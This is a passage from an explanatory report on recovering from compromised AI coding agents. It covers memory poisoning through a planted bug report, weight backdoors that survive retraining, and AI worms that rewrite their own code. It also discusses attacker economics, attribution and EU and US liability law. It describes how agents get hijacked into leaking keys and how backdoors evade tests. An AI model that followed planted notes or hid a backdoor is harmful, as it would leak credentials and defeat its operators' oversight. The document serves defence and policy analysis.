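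Next the company revokes credentials, including the agent's own logins and every key the agent may have exposed. Deleting a key from the current code is not enough, since a repository keeps earlier versions that the outsider can still read. The company also has to look for access that an intruder has added. The Toronto worm, for example, installed its own login keys on the machines it captured, and those would keep working after a password change. If the company skips this step, the outsider can use a stolen key to get back in and plant the note again, even if staff have thoroughly cleaned the agent.

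Staff then preserve the evidence by copying the logs, memory, settings, extensions and exact model version to storage that the agent cannot alter. Without these copies, the company may never learn that the convention came from a bug report. If it then reopens the same path, the same report or a new one can restore the implant. The company also wouldn't know when the compromise began, so it couldn't determine which backups are safe.

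#### Replacing the model

The company can now install a fresh copy of the model and check that its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file, matches the one the developer published. If the company keeps the old file and its weights contain a backdoor, later cleaning will not remove it. Adapters and compressed versions also need replacing, since they may contain altered weights.

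A matching hash shows only that the company has the file the developer released. If that release contained the backdoor, installing a verified copy would bring the backdoor back, and the company would need a different model. A customer who uses the model through a provider's service can't check the file and has to rely on the provider or switch.

Retraining the suspect model is a poor substitute for replacing it. In the experiments on persistence through training, ordinary clean training often weakened a backdoor without eliminating it. Matsuoka also cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while it trains. This improved removal in the models tested, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger. It is worth trying when no clean copy exists, but the owner has no good way to confirm that it worked, because without the trigger, a model that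 still has a backdoor can give the same answers to every test as one that doesn't.

If an agent learns from its own conversations, the company needs a version of the weights from before the poisoning, and it must keep the poisoned conversations out of the next round of training. If it trained the restored model on those conversations, the model would learn the attacker's behaviour again.

#### Rebuilding memory and settings

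In this example, installing a new model doesn't help, because the false convention is in the notes. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin the company knows, instead of restoring the whole old database. Staff might keep conventions that appear in the company's approved documents and discard any they can trace only to a session summary. This loses some useful notes but also removes any later copies of the planted instruction. A single surviving copy could restart the misplacement the next time someone mentions a payment provider.

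The company should also check the code. If the agent has put keys in a dozen source files, it may read those files as examples of how the team works, and the habit could return even without a planted note.

The next step is to restore start-up files, settings, tool descriptions and extensions from versions the company has approved. When malware altered coding agents' settings in May 2026, its start-up commands ran each time an infected project opened. Matsuoka reports that these commands ran the credential thief again and searched the disk for other projects to infect. One overlooked project on a developer's laptop could therefore reinfect all the others after they had been cleaned.

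#### Checking backups before reconnecting

If the company keeps daily backups for 30 days, all of them were made after the outsider planted the convention, so restoring any of them would bring it back. The company needs an older copy or the rebuilt memory. It should mark the contaminated backups so that nobody restores one later after an unrelated failure, and ensure that the agent's credentials can't alter backups or make them expire. Matsuoka advises keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, since an attacker who wants to destroy data also has reason to destroy the backups.

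Finally, the company reconnects the agent in stages. It first runs the agent with dummy keys on ordinary payment tasks, over several restarts, because an implant that acts only some of the time can easily pass a single test. It then restores access to the repository. It restores messages and shared memory last, and must first clean the other agents that use them. If the support assistant still has the false convention in its memory, it can copy the convention into its next bug report, and the coding agent will read it once reconnected.

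## What changes for attackers, defenders and the law?

The software company has spent days of staff time cleaning its coding agent and replacing its keys, while the outsider may have spent an hour writing a bug report. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* goes further, claiming that each new infection by its own worm costs the attacker nothing because the worm runs on its victims' computing power. That is nearly right for computing, but an attack has other costs, and giving up control of it adds more. Criminal law already covers most of what such an attacker does, but it is much less clear what the makers and users of the software owe to anyone.

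### Is the next victim free?

The attacker's marginal cost, or what one more victim adds to their spending, was already close to zero for conventional worms, according to the Toronto paper. Unlike them, the Toronto worm also tailors its attacks, which used to take paid experts.

An exploit costs about the same to build however many machines it works on. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used software and left most unusual systems alone. If an agent can do the work cheaply, a small clinic's neglected booking system becomes worth attacking. Criminals have also relied on ransomware partly because tailoring the crime to each victim cost too much, but an agent could read a victim's documents to find the most profitable use for them. Zhuo and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure any attacker's profits.

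Stolen computing power isn't quite free, because the attacker could sell it instead of using it. Help Net Security reports that underground shops charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for access to AI models. If a worm made 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each to attack one machine, it would use 5 million tokens, which the attacker could have sold for between $0.50 and $125. Access to a small open model like the Toronto worm's would presumably sell near the bottom of that range, so zero is a fair approximation of the attacker's cost.

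Development costs far more. The Toronto worm's model was free to download, but six researchers had to design the harness around it. An attacker only has to develop a harness once, and freely available frameworks such as ARTEX reduce the cost.

The attacker then has to recover that cost before defenders end the campaign. Let F be the cost of development, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that an attempt leads defenders to discover the campaign and stop it. On average the attacker gets 1/*q* attempts, which produce about *p*/*q* victims. The average cost per victim is therefore:

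F ÷ (p/q) = Fq/p

The table uses the Toronto worm's 44% success rate and an invented development cost of $100,000.

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign | Expected victims | Average cost per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44 | $2,273 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 440 | $227 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,400 | $23 |

The cost per victim varies a hundredfold across the rows, even though computing is free in all of them. The formula is crude, since discovering a worm in one company wouldn't necessarily stop its copies in another. Still, a noisy attack reaches fewer victims, which raises the cost of each.

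Current agents leave signs that defenders can detect. Machines that the Toronto worm captured connected back on unusual network ports. Its heavy use of graphics processors could also reveal it, and its slow spread gives defenders time to notice. The researchers deliberately left out features for hiding, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect. Stolen cloud access also tends not to last. Help Net Security describes a botnet that made millions of calls to AI models with leaked credentials but lost its access after about 24 hours.

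The company's coding agent would cause no such spike, because the company already expects to pay for the agent's computing and the planted note adds almost nothing to the bill. In this kind of attack, the effort goes into planting the text and collecting the result. An outsider who writes a separate bug report for each company has to learn something about each one, and many of the reports will fail. One malicious extension can reach every company that installs it, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the work for each.

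Defenders have to spend time even on attacks that don't work. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Real exploits are also increasing. In August, Google counted 22 exploits for flaws that had no patch yet, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025, though the count doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet told TechTarget that the usual controls remain useful against AI threats, but that these threats "make weak execution more expensive".

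Defenders can also spread their costs across many users, since one patch protects everyone who installs it. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own attacking agents, confine them to audited test networks, and use the findings to train agents that can only defend. The misuse of ARTEX, which its developer released for authorised testing, is a reason for caution.

### When the attacker can't call it off

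An attacker who leaves a compromised system undirected gives up the ability to spare a hospital or to stop when the victim pays. The operator of Operation Snowball kept this kind of control, putting three machines off limits and sometimes telling the agent to stop.

Limits written in advance can replace some human control. Stuxnet's developers restricted the sabotage to particular equipment and set the program to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. The Toronto paper suggests that a state could build target selection into an AI worm in the same way. But the Toronto agents sometimes rewrote their own code, so the researchers relied on containment the agents couldn't reach. An attacker has no such containment on a victim's network, which makes it harder to build a precise AI weapon that works without human direction than the paper implies.

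Losing control also damages a ransom business. Suppose a victim expects a further loss L unless the attack ends, and paying has a chance *s* of ending it. Paying a ransom R makes financial sense only if:

R < sL

A victim who stands to lose $1 million might pay up to $900,000 if they are 90% sure that payment will end the attack, but only up to $200,000 if they are 20% sure. Surviving copies of the Toronto worm can recapture machines that their owners have cleaned, so a criminal using a similar worm might be unable to keep a promise to leave a paying victim alone. If that happened, other victims would hear about it and might pay less.

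If a state agrees to a ceasefire, an attack that continues could look like a deliberate breach, even if nobody in the government can stop it. Governments faced this problem with naval mines. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control, and requires each side to clear its mines when the war ends. No treaty sets a comparable rule for computer worms.

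Someone else may also take over the compromised system. Criminals already compete for the same machines. The server that held exploit_agent also contained scripts for removing other attackers' webshells (hidden programs for controlling a web server). A backdoor's trigger works for anyone who learns it. An implant made of text is even easier to take over, because a rival who can write to the same notes could change where the agent puts the keys. An attacker's own agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, since it has to read whatever it finds on its victims' machines.

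These risks should deter an intelligence service that wants to reach one target without attracting attention, or a gang that depends on its reputation for honouring ransoms, from letting agents run without human control. As this predicts, a person kept checking in during most of the criminal cases described earlier. But the operators may have stayed involved only because their agents still needed help, and better models would remove that need.

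The risk of losing control does little to deter a saboteur who wants widespread damage, or the attacker that Zhuo and colleagues describe, who wants the largest total profit and doesn't care which victims supply it. Symantec captured instructions that allowed an agent to take 100,000 steps without approval, which suggests that some criminals are willing to accept the risk. States sometimes accept it too, as with NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia's military. The deterrent is also much weaker when an attacker plants a note with one narrow job, because an agent that misplaces keys can cause serious losses but won't start attacking hospitals.

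### Who planted it, who set it off and who gains

Investigators often trace a conventional intrusion by finding out who rented its command-and-control server and which other attacks used it. The company's agent received no orders, so there is no such server to trace. Three people may also have played separate parts in the attack.

| Part | In the company's case | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
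| Planter | The outsider who filed the false bug report | The account and network address behind the report, if the logs still exist |
| Person who set it off | A customer who asked about a payment provider | The customer's message, which reveals nothing about the planter |
| Beneficiary | Whoever uses the exposed keys | Logins made with the keys |

Investigators may learn nothing about the other parts from evidence about one. The keys are in code that many people can read, so the thief may have found them by chance or bought them. The customer has done nothing wrong. By the time anyone looks for the person who planted the bug report, the report may be months old and the account abandoned.

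Who benefits from an implant is weak evidence of who planted it. If investigators found a model with a secret loyalty to a politician, the politician might have ordered it. A supporter could also have trained it without asking, or an opponent could have planted it for investigators to find.

Even a captured server may reveal little about who ran it. On the exploit_agent server, Google's analysts found comments in Russian and signs that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. These clues narrow the search, but they don't identify the operator, and a language is easy to imitate. In the North Korean campaign against cryptocurrency companies, the fake recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that showed the images were AI-generated but not who had made them.

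This weakens deterrence by punishment, which depends on the chance of identifying the attacker as well as the penalty. If that chance fell from 20% to 2%, the penalty would have to be ten times as heavy to keep the expected punishment the same. A saboteur who never comes back leaves much less evidence than a thief, who still has to collect something and creates new evidence with every use of a stolen key.

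### Who is responsible?

Some of the relevant rules are binding laws and others are advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), listed in the table, is the part of NIST, the US standards agency, that works on AI security.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes | Everyone | 1986, amended since |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
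| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Yes | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes | Manufacturers, and some open-source organisations | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Yes | Mainly manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
| CAISI's notice on agent security | No | Nobody | Published in 2026 |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | No | Nobody | Published in 2025 |

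#### The attacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It is a separate offence to intentionally cause unauthorised damage by knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command".

An attacker can't avoid liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by arguing that the system chose its own steps. Robert Morris argued that he had never meant his worm to do damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Congress has since divided the damage offences according to whether the attacker caused the damage intentionally, recklessly or otherwise.

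The planted note is a harder case. The outsider filed a bug report through a form open to everyone, and the agent had permission to do everything it did. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse access they already have. Prosecutors might rely on the transmission offence instead, since "information" could include a false sentence about company policy. They would then have to prove intentional damage, which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A key in the wrong file may or may not qualify. Logging in with the stolen key is plainly unauthorised access, so if one person planted the note and another used the key, the second may be easier to convict.

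#### The developer

The Act lets victims sue an attacker, but it does not allow claims under it for negligent software design. To sue the agent's developer, the company would have to rely on contract or ordinary negligence law, and licence terms often limit such claims.

European law puts more duties on developers. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. This wording fits a weight backdoor well. A false entry in a deployed agent's memory is neither training data nor a component used in training, although the general duty to resist outsiders could cover it. Article 15 also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release, but it concerns biased outputs.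 It is also unclear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory counts as "learning" under that rule.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the same regulation, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act.

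Article 15 probably wouldn't cover the company's coding agent, because writing payment software isn't normally a high-risk use. An attacker could still do a great deal of damage through the agent.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. Standards based on performance tests could miss a well-made implant, because it may not disrupt anything those tests measure.

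Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This cybersecurity requirement has been in force since 2 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It could help keep an intruder from altering the weights, but it doesn't protect the notes that a customer's agent keeps.

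#### Reporting an attack

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, which probably includes a coding agent that customers install. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. National response teams share the notifications, which could help them recognise when one campaign is behind similar failures in many companies.

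The Commission places the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty on manufacturers, so the company that merely uses the agent doesn't have it, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) tells "all entities" to report. If the leaked keys exposed customers' personal data, EU data-protection law would still generally require the company to notify its regulator within 72 hours.

The manufacturer's reporting period starts when it learns of the problem. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint or a news report can start it, even for a product the manufacturer no longer supports, but that the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for problems. If an implant's effects look like careless programming, the reporting period might never start.

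The definitions leave another gap. Under the wording in Prighter's *Chapter 2*, a severe incident includes one that could introduce or run "malicious code" in the product or a user's systems, but a false sentence about company policy contains no code. A manufacturer might also deny that the agent has a vulnerability, much as Anthropic did after Cisco altered Claude Code's memory. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it isn't binding.

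#### The extension author and the operator

An author who knowingly publishes a malicious extension is an attacker, but the case is harder when an intruder has altered an honest author's extension. If the author sells it, the reporting duties may apply. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source projects, must report only to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. An unpaid author may have no duty to report. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, but it exempts free and open-source tools. Companies may therefore install extensions that nobody has a legal duty to look after.

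The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer remains fully liable for a defect even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. But the directive provides compensation only to individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company couldn't use it to recover losses from leaked keys.

The operator often bears the loss, and may also have to answer to its customers for giving the agent real payment keys. Official guidance, though voluntary, could influence how a court judges that decision. CAISI's 2026 notice offers little help so far, because in it CAISI asks experts how to secure agents instead of setting a standard. OWASP's more specific list includes hijacked goals, abused privileges, poisoned memory and compromised suppliers among the main risks for agents, but it doesn't define how much protection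 is enough. A company that ignored the list might still struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the attack.
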